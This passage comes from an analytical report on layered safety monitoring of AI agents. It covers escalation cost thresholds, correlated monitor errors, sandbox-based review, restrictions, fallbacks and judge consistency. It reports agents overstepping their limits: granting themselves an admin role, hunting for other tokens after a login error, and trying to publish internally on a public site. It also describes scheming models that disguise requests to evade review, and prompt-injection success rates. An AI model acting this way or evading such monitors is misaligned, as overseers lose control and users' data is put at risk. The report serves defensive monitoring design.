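| Handling of the middle band | Cost with a perfect reviewer | Cost with a reviewer who has s = 0.5 and c = 0.95 |
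|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,900 | $19,000 | about $69,000 |
| Stronger monitor first, then the better of review and blocking | about $11,000 | about $15,000 |

Both figures in the second row include $10,000 for the harmful action that the stronger monitor cleared and $38 for 1,900 checks at two cents each. The perfect reviewer then examines the 103 cases for about $1,000. The weaker reviewer should not see them, because a 7.8% chance of harm is far above that reviewer's upper threshold of 0.74%. Blocking all 103 instead costs about $4,800.

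The threshold formulas also determine which cases to escalate. For this monitor, at two cents a check, they give a band from about 0.03% to 4.1%. The price of a check has almost no effect on this band. In the formula for the lower threshold, the check contributes two cents and the monitor's false alarms contribute $2.50, so even a free check would hardly move the threshold. A company that wants to send more low-scoring cases to a second monitor therefore needs one with fewer false alarms rather than a cheaper one.

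The 5% rate, like a human reviewer's, has to be measured on middle-band cases. If it were 14%, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmless security questions, the stronger monitor would leave about 273 cases instead of 103.

### Errors that both monitors share

A second monitor adds little if it is uncertain about the same cases for the same reasons as the first. There is good evidence that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models.

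*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Upgrading both stages of a cascade may therefore improve each one but reduce how much the second adds to the first.

The harm from a shared error depends on whether it is a missed case or a false alarm. A low-threshold cascade blocks a case only if both monitors flag it. If the two tend to miss the same harmful cases, little is lost, because those cases would never have reached the second monitor. A tendency to raise the same false alarms is more harmful because it prevents the second monitor from doing its main job, which is to clear the first monitor's false alarms.

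In other arrangements, the danger is that the monitors miss the same things. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) considers a case where three strong models judge whether an agent should pay an invoice, and all three read the same e-mail. If the e-mail is a convincing forgery, three approvals are hardly better evidence than one. The paper adds that published designs rarely give monitors different sources of evidence.

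Pairing a probe with a language model is one way to do that, since the probe works from activations and the language model from text. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the small language-model classifier than the scores of two language-model classifiers were with each other. Averaging the probe with the small classifier also caught more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. (They chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

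At the other extreme, Claude Code's two stages use the same model and read the same input, and only the final instruction differs. The second stage adds little computation because the system can reuse nearly all of the first stage's. But it also gets no new information, so if the record does not show which job the agent was cancelling, more reasoning will not reveal it.

Giving a monitor more facts can work better. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes an approver that runs each command in a sandbox and gets a short report of what changed. In one case, Claude Code's classifier allowed a command that ran a deployment tool exactly as the user had asked, but the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a requested database migration deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the approver to block the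 command without reading the program it ran.

The extra evidence added little time or cost. A typical report was under one kilobyte, and the approver took about as long to decide with it as without it. The cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the sandbox added about half a second per allowed command. The report can't help with effects that a sandbox can't reproduce, such as a message to a real customer.

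Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic made other changes at the same time, so the added context may not account for all of the improvement.

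Knowing more about an action's effects does not settle whether the user permitted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails can judge permission by presenting each scenario with four different sets of authorisation, so a guardrail that judges only the operation will get some of them wrong. Guardrails judged both cases correctly in as few as 4 and as many as 23 of 24 linked pairs. A second stage for cases about consent should have to pass a test like this one, since a good score on recognising dangerous commands is little evidence that it can judge permission.

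### Whether uncertainty is the right reason to escalate

The methods discussed so far pass on the cases that the cheap monitor is uncertain about. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) gives the standard argument for this. Language models are expensive to run, so they should be used where the probe is least reliable. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a further check. The two monitors also make different kinds of error, so combining them should help.

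One method uses a probe to look for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. It ranks a batch of conversations by probe score, sends the ones nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averages the model's score with the probe's. It uses the middle of the ranking instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe's scores are poorly calibrated.

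The results partly support the argument. Combining the probe with a small language model improved results, even though that model performed worse than the probe. A cascade that sent 40% of cases to one mid-sized model did as well as using that model on every case. With the strongest model, though, the cascade used less compute but only matched the accuracy of the model alone.

Sending cases from the middle of the ranking to the stronger monitor makes sense only if about half the cases are positive, as they were in these datasets. At the invented company, 98,000 of 100,000 actions fall in the low band, so the 1,900 actions nearest the middle of the ranking would all come from deep inside that band. The stronger monitor would review only actions that are not in doubt. With real traffic, it is necessary to select actions using score thresholds or starting from the top of the ranking.

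A single score is also a thin measure of uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, use a richer one for diffusion language models, which produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. A simple probe scores every step. If the score falls within a small margin of the probe's decision boundary, that step counts as hesitation:

hesitation = number of steps with |distance from boundary| < τ

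The system escalates a case when this count exceeds a limit, and a larger probe then reads the stretch of steps that contains the hesitation. The count was a good predictor of the simple probe's errors. The simple probe's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) was about 30 points lower on cases with the most hesitation than on cases with none. When cases were split only by whether they contained any hesitation, the gap was only 10 to 14 points.

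The most useful test compared the two probes on the escalated cases. When half the cases were escalated based on hesitation, the larger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on them than the simple one. The advantage was about 7 points when escalation was based on the language model's own uncertainty about its words. Hesitation was therefore better at identifying cases that the larger probe could correct.

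The full system beat every other probe-based monitor in the comparison. But a small language model trained as a guard did better on unfamiliar data, with an F1 score of 80 against 72 to 75 on one dataset. The experiments cover only diffusion models of up to 16 billion parameters. The same count may not work for most language models, which generate one token at a time.

### Predicting whether the stronger monitor would help

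Pona, Kazemi and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure, however well one measures it. A case may confuse both monitors, in which case escalating it wastes money. A probe may also be confidently wrong about a case that the expert, their name for the stronger monitor, would get right. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore try to predict the benefit of escalation directly. They define the delegation value of a case as:

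delegation value = P(expert gives the correct label) − P(probe gives the correct label)

Each P is the probability that a monitor assigns to the true answer. If a case is harmful and the probe gives it a 30% chance of harm while the expert gives it 90%, the delegation value is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. If the case is harmless and the monitors give those same scores, the value is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, because the expert's estimate is further from the truth than the probe's.

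The true answer for a new case is unknown, so the value of escalating it has to be predicted. The researchers compute this value on labelled cases and train a second probe to predict it from the same activations as the first. The system escalates a case when the predicted value is high enough, and the expert's score then replaces the first probe's.

Two examples show how uncertainty routing differs from routing with the second probe. The first probe correctly gave a low-stakes radiology report on a wrist a score of 0.05. Because that score lay near the middle of the batch, uncertainty routing sent the report to the expert, which wrongly classified it as high-stakes. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66 and did not escalate it. In the other example, the first probe confidently misclassified a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. Uncertainty routing did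 not escalate it, but the second probe did, and the expert correctly classified it as high-stakes.

The car example matters for a monitor with a middle band because some harmful actions score too low to fall in the band. At the invented company, 3 of the day's 20 harmful actions do, and any band that included them would also send thousands of harmless actions to the second monitor. A prediction of delegation value could in principle pick out the 3 harmful ones, but it would first need labelled examples of confident misses, which are the hardest to collect.

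**Setting the threshold.** The researchers choose the cut-off on predicted value with Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure that treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. Suppose a company wants to escalate at most 35% of cases:

1. On one set of past cases, it estimates how many cases each candidate threshold would escalate and how accurate the result would be. It drops any candidate that another one beats on both counts.
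2. On a separate set, it starts with the strictest candidate and tests the hypothesis that the true escalation rate is above 35%.
3. If the data reject that hypothesis, the candidate passes and the company tests the next, less strict one. It stops at the first failure.
4. From the candidates that passed, it picks the one with the best estimated accuracy.

With 500 cases in the second set and a permitted error of 10%, a threshold passes if it escalates no more than about 160 of them, or 32%. This limit is below the 35% budget to allow for sampling error. The procedure guarantees at least a 90% probability that the chosen threshold stays within the budget.

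The company can also set a minimum accuracy and look for the threshold that meets it with the fewest escalations. Pona and colleagues tried this 500 times with different random splits of the data and a target of 80% accuracy. Learn-then-Test chose a threshold that missed the target in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for simply picking a threshold that looked accurate enough. But Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in about a third of trials, and when it did find one, it escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

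For a monitor on real traffic, the budget guarantee is much easier to use than the accuracy guarantee because checking the escalation rate only requires counting past cases, without labeling them. Measuring accuracy requires labels, and accuracy is the wrong target when harm is rare, since a monitor that allows all of the company's actions is 99.98% accurate. A guarantee about misses would require a good supply of known harmful cases. Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones, so neither holds after a sudden change in traffic.

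The researchers tested the method on four of the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had used, with a much larger language model as the expert. At a budget of 35%, it beat uncertainty routing by 2.8 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Almost all of the gain came from the new signal, since ranking each batch by predicted delegation value, without the calibrated threshold, still gained 2.8 points of accuracy and 3.8 points of AUROC.

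The gains were larger with a weak expert, a small language model that was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets. At the same budget, the method scored 4.4 points higher in AUROC and 6.6 points higher in accuracy. It found the minority of cases in which the weak expert was right and the probe was wrong, and it stopped escalating at about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed 80%. A rule that must use its whole quota keeps escalating cases after it has run out of ones where escalation helps. Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues do, limits the damage from those extra calls to the expert but doesn't avoid them.

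These results do not yet show that a company should abandon a band based on costs. They come from a comparison with routing around the middle of a ranking, on data where half the cases were positive. The second probe's predictions were also fairly weak. For the strong expert, their rank correlation with the true delegation value was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. On two of the four datasets, the average potential gain was slightly higher for cases selected by uncertainty than for those selected by the new method, although uncertainty selected far fewer.

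The definition also counts both kinds of error equally. Correcting a miss or a false alarm can be worth +0.6 in either case, but at the invented company, correcting a miss saves up to $10,000 and correcting a false alarm saves up to $50. A company could instead use its own M and B to train the second probe to predict the money saved.

As a simpler first step that needs no new probe, the company can run the stronger monitor on a labelled sample from each part of the scale and count how often it corrects the weaker monitor's mistakes and how often it overturns correct decisions. If it mostly corrects mistakes between 0.1% and 2% but overturns more correct decisions than it fixes wrong ones above 2%, the escalation band should end at 2%, even if the weaker monitor is still unsure somewhat above that point.

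A low delegation value can mean that the cheap monitor is already right, or that the stronger one would probably be wrong too. The cheap monitor's score helps distinguish these two cases. If the score is near the bottom of the scale, the company can usually allow the action. If it is in the middle, as it was when the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the company should limit what the action can do or ask someone who knows what the user meant.

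## Restricting an action instead of allowing or blocking it

Restricting an action may limit the damage even when nobody can tell whether the action is harmful. Escalation and human review improve the estimate of p, the probability of harm. A restriction doesn't change p, but it reduces M, the damage from missing a harmful action, by limiting the agent's access or making the result reversible.

Let M′ be the harm that remains possible under the restriction, and F what the restriction costs per case in delay and lost usefulness. Then:

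restrict: F + p · M′

Restricting has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above F / (M − M′).

### Why reversibility can matter more than the score

Suppose the invented company can copy files and records before an agent changes them, for ten cents an action, and can undo a harmful change for $500. Letting the 1,900 middle-band actions run with these copies in place would cost $190 for the copies and $4,500 to undo the 9 harmful actions, or about $4,700 in total. The cheapest arrangement so far, a stronger monitor followed by a perfect reviewer, cost about $11,000.

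The copies are worth making for low-scoring actions too. Making one before each of the 98,000 low-scoring actions would cost $9,800, a hundredth of the cost of human review, and save $28,500 on the 3 harmful actions among them.

All this assumes that someone notices the damage while the copy still exists. If the company notices only four out of five harmful changes, the average harmful action costs $2,400 and the total for the middle band rises to about $21,800, which is more than the $19,000 it would cost to have the perfect reviewer check everything. Some harm can't be undone. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, but if the report had been published, restoring a backup would not have reversed the disclosure.

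Irreversible actions seem to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invented company would have about 800 irreversible actions a day, few enough for its reviewers to check every one, whatever its score. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation, so it could miss that deleting a file became irreversible when a later call deleted the backup. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

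Claude Code already treats reversible actions differently. Anthropic explains that edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. Companies can add their own exceptions. For example, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes allowing the agent to deploy software to a staging area (a test copy of the live service) that is isolated from production and resets every night.

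A reversible substitute like this adds a step for a harmless user, since the change still has to reach the live service. It fails if the test copy is connected to something real. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes that agents make includes assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing.

### The sandbox boundary in OpenAI's Auto-review

A sandbox limits the possible damage before anyone knows what the agent will do. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has no network access by default, and it needs approval to go beyond these limits.

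For a harmless user, this means frequent interruptions and more configuration work. The interruptions can also weaken security. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users switched to a mode with no sandbox, and that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Similarly, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

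Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox but replaces the user's approval with that of a separate agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets out the steps:

1. Codex works inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent does not check its actions.
2. When an action would cross the boundary, Codex requests approval.
3. The reviewing agent reads the request and a compact transcript of the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It does not see Codex's hidden reasoning.
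4. It approves or denies the action and gives its reasons.
5. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, a separate agent reviews the action because OpenAI optimised the main agent to finish the user's task, so the main agent may treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

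The sandbox boundary, rather than a suspicion score, determines which actions are reviewed. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for each of the other 720. Auto-review denied 7 of them, and Codex found a safer route after 4 of those denials, so only 3 interrupted a user. These ratios depend on the kind of work and how the company configures the sandbox.

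OpenAI measured safety mostly on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of harmful cases involving overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. For prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads, it caught 99.3% of attempts to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

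On real traffic, the reviewing agent approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough estimate of the false positive rate, since people sometimes approve requests without understanding them.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gave a less favourable result. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review reduced the success rate by about 70%, much less than 99.3% recall might suggest. However, the two tests used different attacks, and a competitor paid for this one. It also left out the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension and used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since updated.

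OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. Even with an honest model, a sandbox protects only what is outside it, so it would not protect a company's only copy of a customer database if that copy were in the writable folder.

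If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI recommends changing the boundary before changing the reviewing agent. A company might add a particular scratch folder, or permit the one command that runs a project's tests, but should not permit a general tool that can do anything. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar rule for network access. The company allows expected destinations, blocks a list of unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which form a middle band defined without a score.

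### Read-only access and narrower credentials

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything, so it suits requests where it's unclear what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which Claude Code can explore a project but can't edit files until the user approves a plan. Someone who said "clean up old branches" could then see, before approving it, that the plan included the shared copies of those branches. The drawback is that a harmless user has to wait for a fix the agent could have made immediately.

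Restricting an agent to read-only access doesn't prevent harm that comes from reading the data. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, retrieving patients' medical records had an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. A company with sensitive data therefore needs to limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change. One Claude Code setting requires approval for reads outside the project's folders.

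Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what an agent can reach. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. With credentials that didn't allow it to grant that role, Claude would have failed even if the classifier had missed the attempt.

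Narrow credentials sometimes interrupt harmless users, because somebody has to predict what each task will need. When Claude Code stopped work on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or access. The restriction fails if the agent can reach broader credentials. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

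### Holding an action until someone answers

A hold prevents harm only if the extra time produces new information. Claude Code users can require a prompt before particular commands, such as sending code to a shared server, and the classifier can't approve those commands for them. When an action is irreversible and its purpose is unclear, the prompt lets the user say what they meant.

The burden of waiting varies far more than the burden of reading a prompt. A user at the keyboard may lose a few seconds, while someone who left an agent working overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at the first step. Holding an urgent action also does damage.

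Someone must therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If the action ran when time expired, it would go unreviewed whenever reviewers were too busy to answer. In one type of unattended run, Claude Code denies the few actions that would still have prompted a user. If Auto-review times out, OpenAI tells Codex that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Recording timeouts separately from denials also prevents slow reviewers from being mistaken for strict ones.

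If a user says "don't push until I review", Claude Code's classifier blocks the push, but the instruction may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. A rule in the settings file is not lost this way.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

Limiting an agent's tools does little against a user who wants dangerous knowledge, because the harm is in the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes having a less capable model answer instead. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers strictly enough that they would catch some harmless requests, but more than 95% of early sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8.

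That average is a poor guide for users who work in the affected subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback, 93.18% of the answers were correct. When every refusal by Fable 5 was counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable 5's place. On those questions, the user lost almost nothing through the fallback, while a block would have left them with no answer.

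A professional who needs the stronger model loses much more when a request falls back to a weaker one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

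How much protection a fallback to another model gives depends on the difference in capability between the two models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) examines a case in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software flaws and, in one instance, wrote code showing how to exploit one. A fallback to Opus 4.8 would have prevented very little, because Opus could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

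Anthropic had a reason to make the bypass look minor, because the US government had restricted the model after learning of it. The comparison is still the right one. Before relying on a fallback, a company should test whether the weaker model can do the harmful task. Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, using a new classifier that also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that hiding the restriction had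 been the wrong tradeoff and switched to a visible fallback. If a restriction is hidden, a harmless user may rely on a worse answer without knowing that a better one was available.

### Asking for more proof

Online services have a similar problem at login. A login from a new country could come from a thief or from the account's owner on holiday, and blocking all such logins would lock out many owners. With step-up authentication, the service asks for further proof of identity only when a login looks suspicious.

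In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how well login challenges worked at Google, using more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of phishing attempts, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords, and 90% of targeted attacks. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of phishing attempts and 76% of targeted attacks. Questions about things the owner should know, such as a second email address, stopped 73% of automated attempts but as few as 10% of phishing attempts, because phishers often collect personal details along with the password.

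Of the legitimate users who were challenged, 52% failed to sign in, but 97% got into their accounts within a short period, so most were only delayed. Failing a challenge did not get anyone an easier one. This kept attackers from choosing the weakest test, but it could lock owners out until they returned to a familiar device or network.

A challenge is useful when a harmless person can meet it more easily than an attacker can. Asking the user to confirm a deletion works well if an agent has misunderstood its instructions or a prompt injection has hijacked it. The user knows what they wanted, but this doesn't help if the user is the attacker. Proof of profession is a better challenge for questions about dangerous biology. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

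### Rules that no score can override

Claude Code has two types of rule for actions too dangerous to allow based on a low score alone. One type lets a company list commands that must never run. The software blocks these commands before the classifier sees them, and the user can't override the list.

The classifier may never waive a hard denial, but it waives a soft denial if the user has specifically requested that action. A company writes hard denials in ordinary language, such as "never send repository contents to third-party code-review APIs", so the classifier has to interpret them.

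A list of commands is predictable but covers only what somebody thought to include. A hard denial can cover unlisted variants, but it relies on a classifier that may fail to recognise one. Since only the list is unaffected by a monitor's mistakes, a company should use it for any dangerous command it can specify exactly.

These rules are hardest on users with a legitimate reason for a forbidden action. Someone who needs to send code outside the organisation has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An administrator who writes new hard denials but forgets the marker that keeps the defaults accidentally removes the built-in rule against leaking data. A developer's personal exception can also override an organisation's soft denial, so soft denials are unsuitable for firm limits.

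### When acting on an alarm is worse than ignoring it

A good monitor can do harm if its alarms trigger the wrong response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms. They ran 1,562 attempts at tasks such as moving objects, 262 of which failed. They saved the state of the robot and its controlling model at regular points, which let them return to the same moment and try different responses.

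In some trials the robot continued. In others it followed a short recovery script, which made it pause, release anything it was holding, draw back and try again. The researchers ran 128,340 of these continuations. They also calculated what would have happened if the robot had stopped and restarted the task.

Whether the recovery script helped depended on the robot model. For one of the two main models, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which continuing gave a reasonable chance of success. Adding the script raised this to 34. For a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

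To find out whether an alarm was worth acting on, the researchers calculated the highest false positive rate at which intervening would still pay. In simplified form:

break-even rate = odds of failure × (average saving per failure / cost per false alarm)

In one main condition, about 14% of attempts failed, which gives failure odds of 0.159. The researchers measured losses in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt was equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A simple monitor based on lack of progress caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so stopping saved just 0.079 resets per failure. Each false alarm wasted 1.24 resets. Stopping would therefore break even at a false positive rate of about 1%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a monitor that detected every failure at the start would break even at a false positive rate of only about 3%.

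No real monitor was shown to do better than never intervening in the two main conditions, whether the response to an alarm was a reset or the recovery script. Yet the same monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing. Replacing the reset with the recovery script reduced the extra loss from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, even though the alarms were identical. Monitors did better where failures were more common, and one beat never intervening in three of six tests with weakened robots.

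These break-even rates don't apply to AI agents. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so missing one wasted a few minutes and broke nothing. A missed harmful action by an agent can do hundreds of times as much harm as a wrongful block.

By the same calculation, if a monitor caught all 20 of the invented company's harmful actions a day and the company blocked whatever it flagged, the break-even false positive rate would be about 4%. If the company instead restricted flagged actions at a cost of $5 each, and this prevented $9,500 of the $10,000 harm from each harmful action, the break-even rate would be about 38%. A monitor with a false positive rate of 10% would be worth having if the company restricted flagged actions, but blocking them would cost the company more than having no monitor.

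## Sampling again: a second score or a second attempt

"Resampling" refers to two practices. In one, the monitor scores the same action several times, and the system averages the scores or takes a vote. In the other, the system refuses the action and asks the agent for a different one. Repeated scoring can only improve the estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful, while a new attempt can remove the doubtful part of the action.

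### What averaging can remove

Part of a monitor's error changes from run to run, because the model picks its words partly at random and servers do not compute exactly the same way twice. The rest recurs in every run, because the monitor misreads the command in the same way each time. Averaging scores from several runs reduces only the part that changes.

Let σ² be the variance of a single score's error, and r the correlation between the errors of two scores of the same case. Then:

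variance of the mean of n scores = σ² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors of different runs have a correlation of r = 0.6, the average of five runs has a variance of 0.04 × 0.68. The standard deviation therefore falls only from 0.2 to about 0.165, whereas it would fall to 0.089 if the errors were independent. With r at 0.6, averaging more runs can't bring it below 0.155.

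Suppose a harmless action should score 0.3 below a threshold, and the scoring errors follow a bell curve. A single score puts the action on the wrong side of the threshold 6.7% of the time, and the average of five scores does so 3.4% of the time. An engineer who assumed the five errors were independent would expect 0.04%. Using five times the compute only halves the error rate, though that may still be worthwhile.

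An r of 0.6 is realistic. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese school essays three times each and split the variation in marks into its sources. Excluding each model's overall harshness, which calibration can correct, about two thirds of the error was the same in every run, so r was about 0.66. Including harshness, r was about 0.8. Both figures are probably too low, because a mistake that all twelve models shared would have counted as a real quality of the essay. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the marking makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

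A company can check whether averaging is worth trying by scoring just a few hundred cases twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two scores. This is the variance that averaging could remove, and measuring it requires no labels. In the example above, two runs would typically differ by about 0.18. If the company's runs differ by only 0.02, more runs of the same monitor will achieve almost nothing.

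### How consistent model judges are

Most studies of consistency use models that compare two chatbot answers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested a task much closer to monitoring, in which judge models read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then called the record safe or unsafe. The researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's word choice. Two identical runs disagreed on 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3%.

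Comparisons of chatbot answers can be less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reran GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on 500 prompts. 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, but changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. A monitor's average flag rate could likewise stay steady while its decisions on particular actions kept changing.

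These three studies also changed the instructions or the model:

| Study | Verdicts that changed on an identical rerun | With changed instructions | With a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 0.7–6.8% | up to 9.1 points more | 12–37% |
| Yagubyan | 13.6% | 25% | 24% |
| Yorke | 21.2% | 23–47% | 35–38% |

The rows use somewhat different measures, so they can't be compared with one another, but within each row an identical rerun usually changes the fewest verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, because rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning did. The 9.1 points in the first row come from moving a policy's exceptions into a section at the front, which three annotators agreed left the meaning unchanged. Some of Yorke's changes also altered what the judge was supposed to value, so wording alone does not explain Yorke's higher figures.

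Consistency also varies widely between models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one set of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A company therefore has to measure the consistency of its own monitor with its own prompt.

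Five calls will probably provide more information if they use different wordings or models than if they repeat one prompt. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed different models' verdicts on largely different cases, so combining models should cancel out some of these errors. They leave that to future work, and other evidence suggests that the gain is limited.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the limit as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

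effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

On a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average member alone. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the panel's accuracy from 67% to 71%. But on a more general dataset, the three strong models alone beat the mixed panel, so greater independence does not always make up for including weaker models.

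*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes on a language-reasoning test. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same quality. The best single model matched or beat the panel.

Bad labels can make shared error look worse than it is. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with the human verdict in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But each human verdict was one vote by one user, and if that user had an unusual preference, every competent judge would seem to be wrong. Kohli largely avoided this problem by using the majority view of 100 people. A company estimating r on its middle band needs to take similar care with its labels,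 because a single labeller is least reliable on those cases.

### When disagreement is a reason to escalate

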